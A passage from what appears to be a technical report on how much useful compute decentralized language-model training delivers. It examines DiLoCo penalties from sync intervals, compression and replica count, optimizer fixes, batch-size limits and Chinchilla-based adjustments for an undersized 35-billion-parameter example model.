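
With eight replicas, 72% of the gap is already present when they synchronize after every step, and with 64 replicas, 84% is. Synchronizing 30 times as often lowers the compute multiple for eight replicas only from 1.7 to 1.5. Paying for faster links to synchronize more often would therefore recover little of the lost learning. Changing the inner optimizer helps more. With eight replicas and 30 steps between synchronizations, SPlus, which uses signs in a rotated set of coordinates, slightly beat its own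 data-parallel baseline.

So η_H can correct for a change from one interval to another, but the formula wrongly assumes there is no penalty at H = 1. The losses in Charles and colleagues' table come from runs with 30 inner steps, so they already include the penalty for that interval. Anyone who takes the replica penalty from them should correct only for the change from 30 steps to the planned number, to avoid double counting.

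The size of α is another weak point. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with DiLoCo on eight replicas, and its loss rose from 2.76 at 15 inner steps to 2.81 at 50. Using the 21st power again, that increase is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.46. (Their cluster losses at 512 million and 2 billion parameters imply a power of about 20, so the conversion also works for their dataset.) To reproduce that factor, α in Rahman's formula would have to be about 0.35, seven times the value for 250 billion parameters. η_H would then reach zero at around 700 steps, which is implausible, so the logarithmic formula can only be a local approximation for small models.

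### Testing the compression factor

The value of 0.99 for compression is based on Covenant-72B, whose participants compressed their updates 146-fold. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two trained on ordinary clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B at 84.3% and K2 at 82.9%.

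Lidin and colleagues call these comparisons "not fully controlled", since the models differ in data, tokenizer, recipe and number of tokens. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and LLaMA-2-70B about 8.4 × 10²³, so if the two models are equally good, η would be around 1.75. That value reflects the quality of the newer training data more than the effect of compression. The comparison also can't separate the effect of compression from the effects of 30 inner steps and about 17 replicas.

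Sarfi and colleagues ran controlled tests of the same method, SparseLoCo, on smaller models. Rounding the selected values to 2 bits instead of 32 left the loss unchanged at 2.70, but rounding them to 1 bit raised it to 4.79.

Sending only some of the values can give a lower loss than DiLoCo, which sends all of them. With eight replicas and 15 inner steps, SparseLoCo sent about one value in 32 and reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data parallelism. The improvement depends on which values are sent, because sending the same number at random gave 2.98. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that keeping only the largest changes reduces interference between replicas.

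The results are less favourable at 50 inner steps. This table gives the losses for 512 million parameters, where data parallelism again reached 2.69.

| Values sent | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DiLoCo) | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 1 in 4 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.02 |
| 1 in 16 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| 1 in 64 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

Covenant-72B sent one value in 64. At that setting the compressed runs were clearly worse than DiLoCo, and converting the losses gives an η_comp between 0.55 and 0.70. At one value in 16, η_comp is above 1 in all three columns. The best share of values to send increases with the number of inner steps, presumably because a longer round makes meaningful changes to more of the weights. The effects of compression and sync interval therefore depend on each other, although multiplying their factors assumes they are independent.

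Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps and was 140 times larger than these models, so 0.99 may be right for it. In a mixture-of-experts model, SparseLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo (2.776 against 2.803) while sending only one value in 64. At 2 billion parameters, with 16 replicas, 50 inner steps and one value in 16 sent, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism. The gaps to data parallelism correspond to compute multiples of about 1.2 for SparseLoCo and 1.3 for DiLoCo, but because the losses are rounded to two decimals, each multiple could be off by about 0.1 in either direction.

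The data-parallel baseline in these tests may also be weak. It used batches of 4.2 million tokens, and Charles and colleagues found that data parallelism gets worse quickly as batches grow. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the same dataset and number of tokens with batches half as large, and their AdamW cluster reached a loss of 2.646 instead of 2.69. Measured against that loss, SparseLoCo's 2.70 would be a multiple of 1.5 instead of 1.1. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but SparseLoCo's near-equality with the baseline is less informative if the baseline was poorly tuned.

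Changes to the optimizer can recover more than careful compression does. MuLoCo replaces DiLoCo's AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions. IsoLoCo keeps AdamW and evens out the averaged pseudo-gradient in a similar way, once per round. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares them at equal FLOP on a model of 178 million parameters. With eight replicas, both reached a loss more than 2% below DiLoCo's, which is equivalent to using about 1.5 times as much compute. A single cluster could also get part of MuLoCo's gain, because Muon beats AdamW there too. IsoLoCo's gain is easier to attribute to better averaging.

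### When equal loss may not mean equal ability

Local-equivalent compute treats two models with the same loss as equally good. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, reported results that seem to contradict this. They trained the model of about 550 million parameters from nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, once with data parallelism and once with DiLoCo on eight workers. They then trained both models further on dialogues and finally fine-tuned them.

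After the last stage, the data-parallel model answered 33% of MMLU's questions correctly and the DiLoCo model 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Their combined scores for chat abilities were 0.119 and 0.016. A third model, which used DiLoCo for pretraining and data parallelism afterwards, did no better than the second. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

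Acker and colleagues describe DiLoCo's loss as competitive, but they report a gap of 0.15 to 0.20. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 at the same model size and number of replicas. On their curve, a gap of 0.15 to 0.20 corresponds to three to five times the compute. The gap may be larger partly because Acker and colleagues used 100 inner steps with settings that the earlier study had tuned for 30 steps and a different optimizer.

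The DiLoCo model therefore had much less training in local-equivalent terms, so a weaker result was expected. It is unclear whether the loss gap explains the whole collapse. Testing this would require stopping a data-parallel model at the same loss and putting it through the same later stages, which the study did not do.

Other runs show no sign of a general problem. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests at 2 billion parameters, DiLoCo scored higher than data parallelism on two of five benchmarks and lower on three. Covenant-72B also did not collapse during fine-tuning. Its chat version scored 67.4% on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 63.9%, compared with 52.2% for LLaMA-2-70B's chat version and 79.0% for K2's. Loss remains the best common measure, but a builder who cares about a particular ability should test for it at equal loss.

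### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the definition. A language model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate nodes can do most of the writing, since they only need to receive new weights occasionally and return short texts. Rahman considers reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pretraining, and so leaves it out of the model.

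η can be well below 1 even when the work is easy to distribute. Sending the 35-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes more than nine minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the trainer updates the weights every two minutes, the nodes generate answers with weights that are at least four updates old. Those answers reflect an earlier model's behavior, and a change that would have helped that model may not help the current one.

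Trainers can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. The correction works well while the two models are similar, but as they diverge, a few very large weights dominate the update. Training programs therefore usually cap the ratio, which leaves some of the error in place, or discard old answers, which wastes the compute used to generate them.

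The conversion from loss also doesn't carry over directly here, because the goal is not lower loss on ordinary text. An equivalent definition would be the compute that a cluster always generating answers with the latest weights would need to reach the same score on problems the model hasn't practised on. That requires a curve of score against compute for each kind of problem, since curves for mathematics may not hold for programming. The nominal compute also needs a separate count, because generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. The 6PD formula counts only the training, so it omits a quarter of the work even if the trainer uses every answer exactly once.

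### The running example before the replica penalty

Each node in the example holds a full replica, so η_act is 1. For the sync interval, α must be above 0.05, because the model has 35 billion parameters and not 250 billion. A line on logarithmic scales between that value and the 0.35 from Sarfi and colleagues' small model gives about 0.09, a rough guess from two points. At 300 inner steps, η_H is then

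1 − 0.09 × log₁₀(300) ≈ **0.78**

At 30 steps it would be 0.87, so going from 30 to 300 steps multiplies η by 0.90. This is the right correction if the replica penalty comes from runs with 30 steps.

The 300-step interval is still better. With 30 steps, the nodes would compute for only 51% of the time instead of 91%, a much larger loss than 10%. Using 300 steps would also be better than using 100 for any α below about 0.19.

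With Rahman's 0.99 for compression, the estimate becomes

2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ **1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

from which the penalty for averaging 100 replicas still has to come off. The compression factor is the more doubtful of the two, since the example combines Covenant-72B's one value in 64 with ten times as many inner steps. Sending one value in 16 would quadruple the traffic and lower compute utilization from 91% to 72%. That would be a good trade if it raised η by more than about 26%. In Sarfi and colleagues' small models at 50 steps, it more than doubled η.

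## How the penalty grows with the number of nodes

The running example's total of 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is still calculated as if one replica had done all the work averaged across 100 replicas. In controlled experiments, the final loss usually rises with the number of replicas, even when the total number of tokens stays the same. Each new node therefore adds less useful compute than the one before it.

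### A growth rule from the joint law

Charles and colleagues summarized their DiLoCo losses for one to eight replicas in a single formula, which they call a joint scaling law:

**L = 19.226 × P^−0.0985 × M^0.0116**

Here P is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Doubling M raises the loss by 0.8%, which seems harmless until one converts it into compute:

1. To keep the loss constant while M grows, the model must grow as M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.118.
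2. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is proportional to P², so the compute needed for the same loss grows as M^0.24.
3. If every node delivers the same amount of compute, the total grows as M, and the useful part of it grows as M ÷ M^0.24, or **M^0.76**.

With 100 replicas, the model has to be 1.72 times as large, and train on 1.72 times as many tokens, to match a single replica's loss. That takes 3.0 times the compute, so 100 nodes provide about 34 times the useful compute of one node. Doubling the number of nodes multiplies useful compute by 1.7. The hundredth node adds about a quarter as much as the first.

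The baseline here is one-replica DiLoCo, which performs slightly better than ordinary data parallelism. The penalty relative to data parallelism would therefore be a little smaller.

### Three extrapolations to 10,000 replicas

Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty for eight nodes comes from the same experiments. Epoch AI "naively" extrapolates by multiplying the penalty by 1.5 again for every further eightfold increase in nodes, so the penalty grows as M^0.195, where M is the number of nodes.

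Distributed efficiency declines more steeply in Rahman's simulator. For the same model size and number of inner steps, it falls from 0.597 at M = 7 nodes to 0.370 at M = 34, so the penalty grows as M^0.30.

| Rule | Penalty grows as | Compute multiple at 100 replicas | At 10,000 replicas | Most replicas in the underlying experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rule | M^0.195 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
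| Joint law | M^0.24 | 3.0 | 9 | 8 |
| Rahman's trend, continued | M^0.30 | 3.8 | 15 | 16 |

(Rahman's multiples include small penalties for inner steps and compression, which are the same at 7 and 34 nodes and so don't affect the slope.)

Epoch AI's rule and the joint law differ because they summarize the same data differently. The joint law uses one exponent for all model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, although the penalty for extra replicas is largest for the smallest models. It gives a multiple of 1.6 for eight replicas. Epoch AI's multiple of 1.5 matches the measured losses at about 550 million parameters, and the losses at 2.4 billion give 1.35. Rahman's trend is steeper by design, since the simulator generally assumes that methods perform worse outside their tested range.

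All three numbers for 10,000 replicas are guesses, because there is no data at that scale. The joint law is based on data from at most eight replicas, so applying it to 10,000 means extrapolating by a factor of 1,250. The law isn't very precise even within the range of its data. When Charles and colleagues withheld the results for models with 2.4 billion parameters and predicted them from the smaller models, the predicted loss was off by 1.2% on average, which is half the 2.4% effect the law assigns to going from one replica to eight.

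A formula that fits better can be worse for extrapolation. Charles and colleagues also tried several other forms, and the one that best predicted the withheld losses was

**L = A × P^(α + βM) + C**

where α is negative and β is a small positive number. Since βM grows in proportion to the number of replicas, the exponent eventually turns positive, and the formula then implies that larger models have higher losses than smaller ones. Matching it to the losses at 2.4 billion parameters puts that point somewhere between 800 and 1,000 replicas. Charles and colleagues leave the right form as an open problem.

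### Tests with up to 128 replicas

Two studies from 2026 used well over eight replicas, but only with small models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* covers up to 128 replicas at 178 million parameters and up to 64 at 512 million, where runs with 128 ran out of memory. According to the paper, earlier studies had stopped at about 16 to 20 replicas. The next table converts the paper's losses for plain DiLoCo into compute multiples, again relative to a single replica.

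| Replicas | Joint law | Measured, 178 million parameters | Measured, 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 27 | – |

At 512 million parameters, the joint law fits well up to 16 replicas but fails beyond that. Under a power law, each doubling of the replicas would multiply the penalty by the same factor. In the experiments, that factor grows from 1.3 between 8 and 16 replicas to 2.0 between 32 and 64. The largest multiples are rough because the conversion works best for small gaps in loss, but the steepening is clear in the losses before conversion.

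Dividing the number of replicas by the multiple gives the network's useful speed, measured in single nodes. At 178 million parameters, this speed peaks at about seven nodes with 32 replicas and falls below five with 128, so adding nodes beyond the peak would slow the run down.

The number of replicas affects the compute needed far more than the time between exchanges does. At 178 million parameters, going from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the compute needed by about 5, while going from 30 to 240 inner steps between exchanges with 8 replicas multiplied it by 1.5.

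These tests are harsher than a real network because each replica processes so little data per step. The researchers kept the total batch at 524,000 tokens for the 178-million-parameter model, so each of the 128 replicas processed only 4,096 tokens per step, or two sequences of text. A node in the running example processes about 400,000 tokens per step, so its gradients are far less noisy.

Belilovsky and colleagues found that part of the damage comes from a setting nobody had adjusted. A number called β₂ determines how many steps AdamW's running estimate of gradient size covers. When each replica's batch shrinks, the same number of steps covers less text, and the estimate becomes unreliable. The remedy is to lengthen the memory in proportion to the number of replicas. If β₂ is 0.95 with 8 replicas, it should be about 0.994 with 64. At 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, this change alone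 lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849, which reduces the compute multiple from about 6.1 to 4.7. (Their main results list 2.881 for AdamW in the same case, although they state that those runs used the longer memory too.)

Replacing the inner optimizer has a much larger effect. The table gives compute multiples for the 512-million-parameter models. The first three columns of numbers compare each optimizer with the same optimizer on one cluster, and the last compares it with the best single-cluster run, which used SOAP.

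| Inner optimizer | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | 96 replicas, against the best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10 | 20 |
| Muon | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| SOAP | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SPlus | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

SOAP and SPlus both work in rotated coordinates and spread the noise over many directions. AdamW leaves much of the noise in a few directions, where a small error raises the loss most. Belilovsky and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves along the noisiest direction. With 8 replicas, the curvature for AdamW was 86 to 170 times that along a random direction, and with 64 it was 460 to 730 times. For SPlus it was about 1.5 times in both cases. This may be why adding replicas increases the penalty for AdamW but hardly does for SPlus.

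Both optimizers need more memory than Muon, which is a drawback for nodes that can barely hold the model. IsoLoCo changes only the outer step and takes about the same resources to run as plain DiLoCo. At 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, its multiple relative to its own single-replica run is 2.7, almost exactly the value the joint law gives, compared with 5.9 for DiLoCo.

### Do large models escape the penalty?

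The best argument for optimism is that the penalty shrinks as models grow. The two newer studies found the same trend as Charles and colleagues, but with many more replicas. As models grew from 178 to 512 million parameters, the multiple for 64 replicas fell from 9.6 to about 6 with AdamW, from 5.5 to 3.3 with Muon, and from 1.9 to 1.3 with SPlus.

The penalty shrinks with model size at a similar rate in both sets of experiments. The logarithm of the eight-replica multiple falls as P^−0.23 in the data from Charles and colleagues, and the logarithm of the 64-replica multiple falls as P^−0.22 in the model-merging experiments. If this trend continued to 35 billion parameters, AdamW's tenfold penalty at 96 replicas would drop to about 2.4, close to the values from Epoch AI's rule and the joint law for 100 replicas.

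The agreement is partly luck, because two errors in the joint law roughly cancel at 35 billion parameters and 100 replicas. The law leaves out the steepening at high replica counts, which makes it too optimistic, and it applies the same exponent to every model size, which makes it too pessimistic for a large model. These errors may not cancel for other networks.

The extrapolation also extends a trend across two model sizes over a 68-fold increase in size. With four replicas, the multiple relative to data parallelism stopped falling at 2.4 billion parameters. If the penalty for 96 replicas stopped falling at that size too, it would be about 5 at 35 billion parameters.

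Nobody has published a controlled comparison with about a hundred replicas and several billion parameters, which would settle this. Tests with many replicas use models of at most 512 million parameters. Charles and colleagues trained 10-billion-parameter models with at most four replicas, and Covenant-72B averaged about 17 contributors per round, without a matching cluster run. Recent work has often used few replicas too. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which varies the time between exchanges, uses 8 workers to pretrain a 215-million-parameter model, and 8 and 16 to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model.

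### The limit set by batch size

Adding nodes causes a second problem, which would exist even with perfect links. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so only a limited number of steps fit in a fixed time. A network with more nodes can therefore process more text only by processing more of it in each step.

The running example has 990 rounds of 300 inner steps, or 297,000 steps in total. Each node processes 400,000 tokens per step, so the 100 nodes together process 40 million. A thousand such nodes would take the same number of steps but process 400 million tokens in each.

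A larger batch helps because averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy. But the gradient gives the best direction only for a small step. Once the noise is low, each step is limited by how far the model can safely move in that direction, so adding more text barely helps. The batch size at which returns start to diminish is called the critical batch size. It rises during training because, as the loss falls, the useful signal in each gradient gets weaker relative to the noise.

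The nodes could take smaller batches instead. With 40,000 tokens each, a thousand nodes would keep the total at 40 million and finish a step in a tenth of the time. But an exchange would take at least as long as before, so the nodes would need ten times as many inner steps per round to maintain the same utilization, and the extra inner steps would also raise the loss.

DiLoCo tolerates large batches better than data parallelism does. For a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the curves fitted by Charles and colleagues put DiLoCo's best total batch at 1.7 times that of data parallelism when DiLoCo uses one replica, and 3.5 times when it uses eight. A bigger batch means fewer steps for the same text, so a DiLoCo run can finish sooner if it has enough chips to process the bigger batch.

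In the joint fit, the best total batch grows more slowly than the number of replicas, M. It increases as M^0.34, so 100 replicas should use a batch about five times as large as one replica would. If each node instead does as much work per step as a single replica would, the batch becomes 100 times as large. The growth rule M^0.76 comes from runs that used the best batch for each number of replicas, so it is too optimistic for a network whose window forces it to use a larger batch.

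Whether the running example has this problem depends on its critical batch size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* quotes a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues for ordinary training, which puts the critical batch at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For the example's 10.1 trillion tokens, this gives 23 million. The example's batch of 40 million is above that, but DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, which could make up the difference. DeepSeek v3 also used batches of about 63 million tokens, more than twice what the formula gives for its 14.8 trillion training tokens. So 100 nodes are probably near the limit. With 1,000 nodes and ten times the text, the batch would be 400 million tokens, well above the 68 million the formula gives.

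Conventional clusters reach a related limit at a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that they can't efficiently complete a training run of more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months with current technology. As a cluster grows, engineers have to split the matrices into smaller pieces, until moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Beyond this point, adding chips still speeds up the run, but the chips spend more of their time waiting for data.

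There is also a limit, at much larger scales, that adding chips can't overcome. If a model has 120 layers and each step needs four rounds of messages per layer, with a delay of 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least about 4.3 milliseconds. At most about 1.8 billion steps then fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has roughly 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Both limits are higher if larger batches turn out to work. With the formula from Zhang and colleagues, efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

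The running example's nominal training compute is about 1/10,000 of Epoch AI's first limit. A decentralized network of this kind loses most of its efficiency to averaging long before the limits on a conventional cluster matter.

### Averaging in groups

Builders can use hierarchical synchronization to reduce the number of replicas without removing nodes. Nearby nodes form groups and exchange results often within their group, while the groups exchange results with one another only occasionally.

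How much this helps depends on what the members of a group exchange. If they average their gradients at every step, before applying the optimizer, they train exactly as one large node would, and the group counts as a single replica. Ten groups of ten nodes then have M = 10, and the joint law's multiple falls from 3.0 to 1.7, which would raise useful compute by 72%.

The difficulty is bandwidth, because each node in a group of ten would have to send about 1,000 gigabits per step for the 35-billion-parameter model. On links of 100 gigabits per second, this would add 10 seconds to a step that takes 26.5 seconds to compute, and reduce the net gain to about a quarter. Overlapping the exchange with computing could recover much of that. On links of 1 gigabit per second, the exchange would take 17 minutes per step. Full grouping is therefore an option for sites that share fast fibre, but not for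 homes or offices on the public internet.

If the members of a group only average their weights every few steps, they remain separate replicas and keep most of the penalty. With AdamW, most of the loss gap was present even when replicas averaged after every step. Grouping has no obvious benefit in Rahman's figures either. The simulator switches to grouped averaging for its runs with 101 and 625 nodes, whose efficiencies are 0.258 and 0.152. Extrapolating the trend between 7 and 34 nodes, without groups, would give 0.266 and 0.153. The 625-node run also has a larger model, which should have helped.

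Looser grouping can still save traffic and limit the effect of a broken connection. An extreme case is gossip, in which the nodes form random pairs, average within each pair and change partners in the next round. According to Koneputugodage and colleagues, one such exchange is expected to multiply the squared distance of the replicas from their common average by (M − 2) ÷ (2(M − 1)), which is almost exactly one half for a large network. Ten exchanges without training in between would reduce the squared distance about a thousandfold, whether there are 100 nodes or 10,000.

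Gossip reduces the communication needed to synchronize a large network, because each node has to download only one update per round, no matter how many nodes there are. But the replicas keep training and drift apart between exchanges, so replicas averaged in pairs never agree as closely as replicas that all start from the same average. There is also no reason to expect gossip to make the average of many replicas more useful.

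### The running example with 100 replicas

Each of the 100 nodes holds its own replica, and the links are too slow for full grouping, so M is 100. The two rules based on the data from Charles and colleagues give

1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 3.0 ≈ **6.4 × 10²³ FLOP** with the joint law

1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 2.5 ≈ **7.7 × 10²³ FLOP** with Epoch AI's rule

Rahman's efficiency of 0.258 at 101 nodes gives a lower result. It already accounts for inner steps and compression, so it applies to the earlier total of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reduces it to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the penalty stops shrinking once models reach 2.4 billion parameters, the earlier total is instead divided by 5, which gives about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

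A builder who used SPlus or SOAP might do better than all of these. The small-model tests suggest a multiple between 1.5 and 2.5 at 96 replicas, depending on the baseline, and it could be lower for a larger model. This estimate still uses the range of 6.4 to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP because most published decentralized runs have used AdamW. Distributed efficiency is then between 0.30 and 0.37, so roughly two-thirds of the training compute goes to offsetting the losses from using 100 separate replicas with infrequent, compressed exchanges.

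## Quality-adjusted compute: the cost of a model that is too small

The running example's local-equivalent compute, 6.4 to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, is measured against a cluster that trains the same 35-billion-parameter model as the network. A cluster could normally train a model of a better size, but the network's choice of size is limited because every node has to hold a full replica. The last deduction in the estimate accounts for this limit.

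### Why node memory caps the model

Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. The weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, fill only 3 GB at 16 bits each. Even so, a chip with 32 GB cannot train it with standard software, according to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory during training. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down the usual 16 bytes per parameter:

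- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the weight, which preserves changes too small for the 16-bit version to register;
- 8 bytes for the optimizer's two running averages.

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for 40 billion parameters at this rate. But the chips also need room for activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) and temporary buffers, and *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) adds that fragmentation wastes some memory. A model of 35 billion parameters leaves 80 GB for all of this.

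Only larger nodes raise the limit. The eight B200s in a Covenant-72B node have about 1,400 GB of memory, enough for roughly 87 billion parameters by the same rule.

In 100 days, the example network trains its model on 10.1 trillion tokens, or 288 per parameter. The best ratio for a single cluster is around 20 tokens per parameter.

### The Chinchilla loss law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the final losses. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test their results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated its constants:

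**L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ P^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. The second is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too few tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts from a grid of 4,500 guesses and keeps the best result. The original team's program had stopped too early. The constants it produced imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, which is consistent with Chinchilla and the team's two other methods.

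Replacing the original constants with the new ones raises the penalty for the example's small model from 16% to almost 50%.

### Calculating the penalty

The penalty factor, χ, is the least compute that could have reached the run's loss, divided by the compute the run spent. The calculation for the running example has four steps, ignoring the slow links for now:

1. Put the run into the law. With 35 billion parameters and 10.1 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.104 and the token term 0.037. Together they put the loss 0.140 above the floor.
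2. Find the best way to divide that 0.140 between the two terms. Compute is proportional to P × D, so at the optimum a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. This requires 0.3478 × (parameter term) = 0.3658 × (token term), which makes the terms 0.072 and 0.068.
3. Solve each term for its quantity. The best model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 1.8 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × P × D = 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
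4. Divide by the compute spent: χ = 1.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁴ ≈ **0.52**.

A cluster could therefore have reached the same loss with half the compute by training a model almost three times as large on less than a fifth of the text.

The next table follows a 35-billion-parameter model as a single cluster trains it on more and more text.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute spent | χ | Least compute for the same loss |
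|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.00 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 40 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.95 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 0.78 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| 288 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.52 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.26 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |

The penalty for training on twice the optimal number of tokens is only 5%, but it grows quickly beyond that. The last row shows the upper limit: even with unlimited text, the parameter term of the loss stays at 0.104, and a cluster training a model of the best size can match the resulting loss with 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the scaling law holds, a network of these nodes cannot train a dense model worth more than that amount of compute, however many nodes join, as long as each holds a full replica.

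Rahman uses the same kind of penalty, and the four steps closely reproduce the published values. For a run with an overtraining ratio of 7, meaning seven times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, Rahman gives a χ of 0.625 and the steps give 0.620. At a ratio of 51, the values are 0.212 and 0.209. Rahman's ratios assume an optimum of about 25.6 tokens per parameter, whereas the law gives 18 for the example's budget. The example's overtraining ratio is therefore 11 using Rahman's optimum or 16 using the law's, but χ is the same either way because the calculation doesn't use the ratio.

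Matching Rahman's values confirms the arithmetic, but is little evidence that the law holds so far from the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues used at most about 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the example network processes. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a newer loss law and compares it with the Chinchilla form on a large set of training runs. On runs with more text than those used for fitting, the Chinchilla form had more than twice the error of the new law, but the two were about equally accurate for the most distant predictions.

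### Which tokens to count

Slow links and a small model both reduce the value of the running example's compute, and the estimate depends on the method used to combine the two reductions. Rahman calculates χ from all the tokens the network processed, then multiplies it by local-equivalent compute. This gives 0.52 × 6.4 × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the low end and 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP at the high end.

The second method discounts the tokens first. Distributed efficiency, η, is 0.30 to 0.37 in the example, so a single cluster would need 3.0 to 3.7 trillion tokens to train the same model to the same loss. Putting these token counts into the law gives a χ of 0.81 to 0.77 and a total of **5.2 to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP**, about 50% more than the first method.

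Discounting first follows from the definitions. Local-equivalent compute describes a cluster that trains a model of the same shape, so a lower η has to mean fewer tokens. The first method counts some of the waste twice, because it treats about two-thirds of the tokens as lost to slow links and then counts those lost tokens as overtraining.

Suppose a network with an η of 0.30 trains the 35-billion-parameter model on 67 tokens per parameter. A cluster would reach the same loss with 20 tokens per parameter, which is already the best ratio, so no further deduction is needed. Calculating χ from all 67 tokens gives 0.87, which wrongly removes another 13%.

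The lower result could still be right, because η may be lower at 288 tokens per parameter. Charles and colleagues measured the replica penalty at 20 tokens per parameter, and in a heavily overtrained run the same gap in loss cancels a larger share of the tokens. For Rahman's method to give the right total at the low end, the example's 10.1 trillion tokens would have to be equivalent to only 1.7 trillion trained on a cluster, an η of 0.17 instead of 0.30. This possibility is a reason to measure η on overtrained models, but not to apply χ to tokens that η has already discounted. The estimate therefore uses 5.2 to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and keeps 3.3 to 4.0 × 10²³ as a low case.

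### When overtraining is deliberate

Many developers overtrain on purpose, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the 35-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10¹¹ for the equally good 100-billion-parameter model. On a single cluster, training the smaller model takes 1.0 × 10²⁴ more FLOP. Running it saves that much compute after about 7.8 trillion generated tokens, fewer than it was trained on. A popular chatbot could generate that many tokens, but a model that a research group trains for a few experiments probably wouldn't.

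Rahman agrees that some overtraining is desirable, but χ counts all of it as waste. Whether to include χ depends on what the estimate is for. A builder who wants a 35-billion-parameter model because it is cheap to run should leave χ out and use the local-equivalent figure of 6.4 to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, since a cluster would train the same model for that purpose. χ should also be left out of comparisons with the EU's threshold, which is defined in nominal compute.

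A forecaster who wants to know how capable the model will be should keep χ in the estimate and apply it to both sides of any comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, which gives it a χ of about 0.94, so its published training compute needs little adjustment. A small model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter would need a large adjustment.

### Limited text and mixture-of-experts models

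The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. A cluster that runs short of text can train a larger model on the text it has, but a network at its memory limit cannot. In the single-cluster comparison, the 35-billion-parameter model needed 10.1 trillion tokens to match a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8 trillion. If the builders have only 5 trillion tokens of suitable text, they have to train the model on all of it twice. Repeated text normally improves a model less than new text would, so the formula underestimates the run's final loss and overestimates its quality-adjusted compute.

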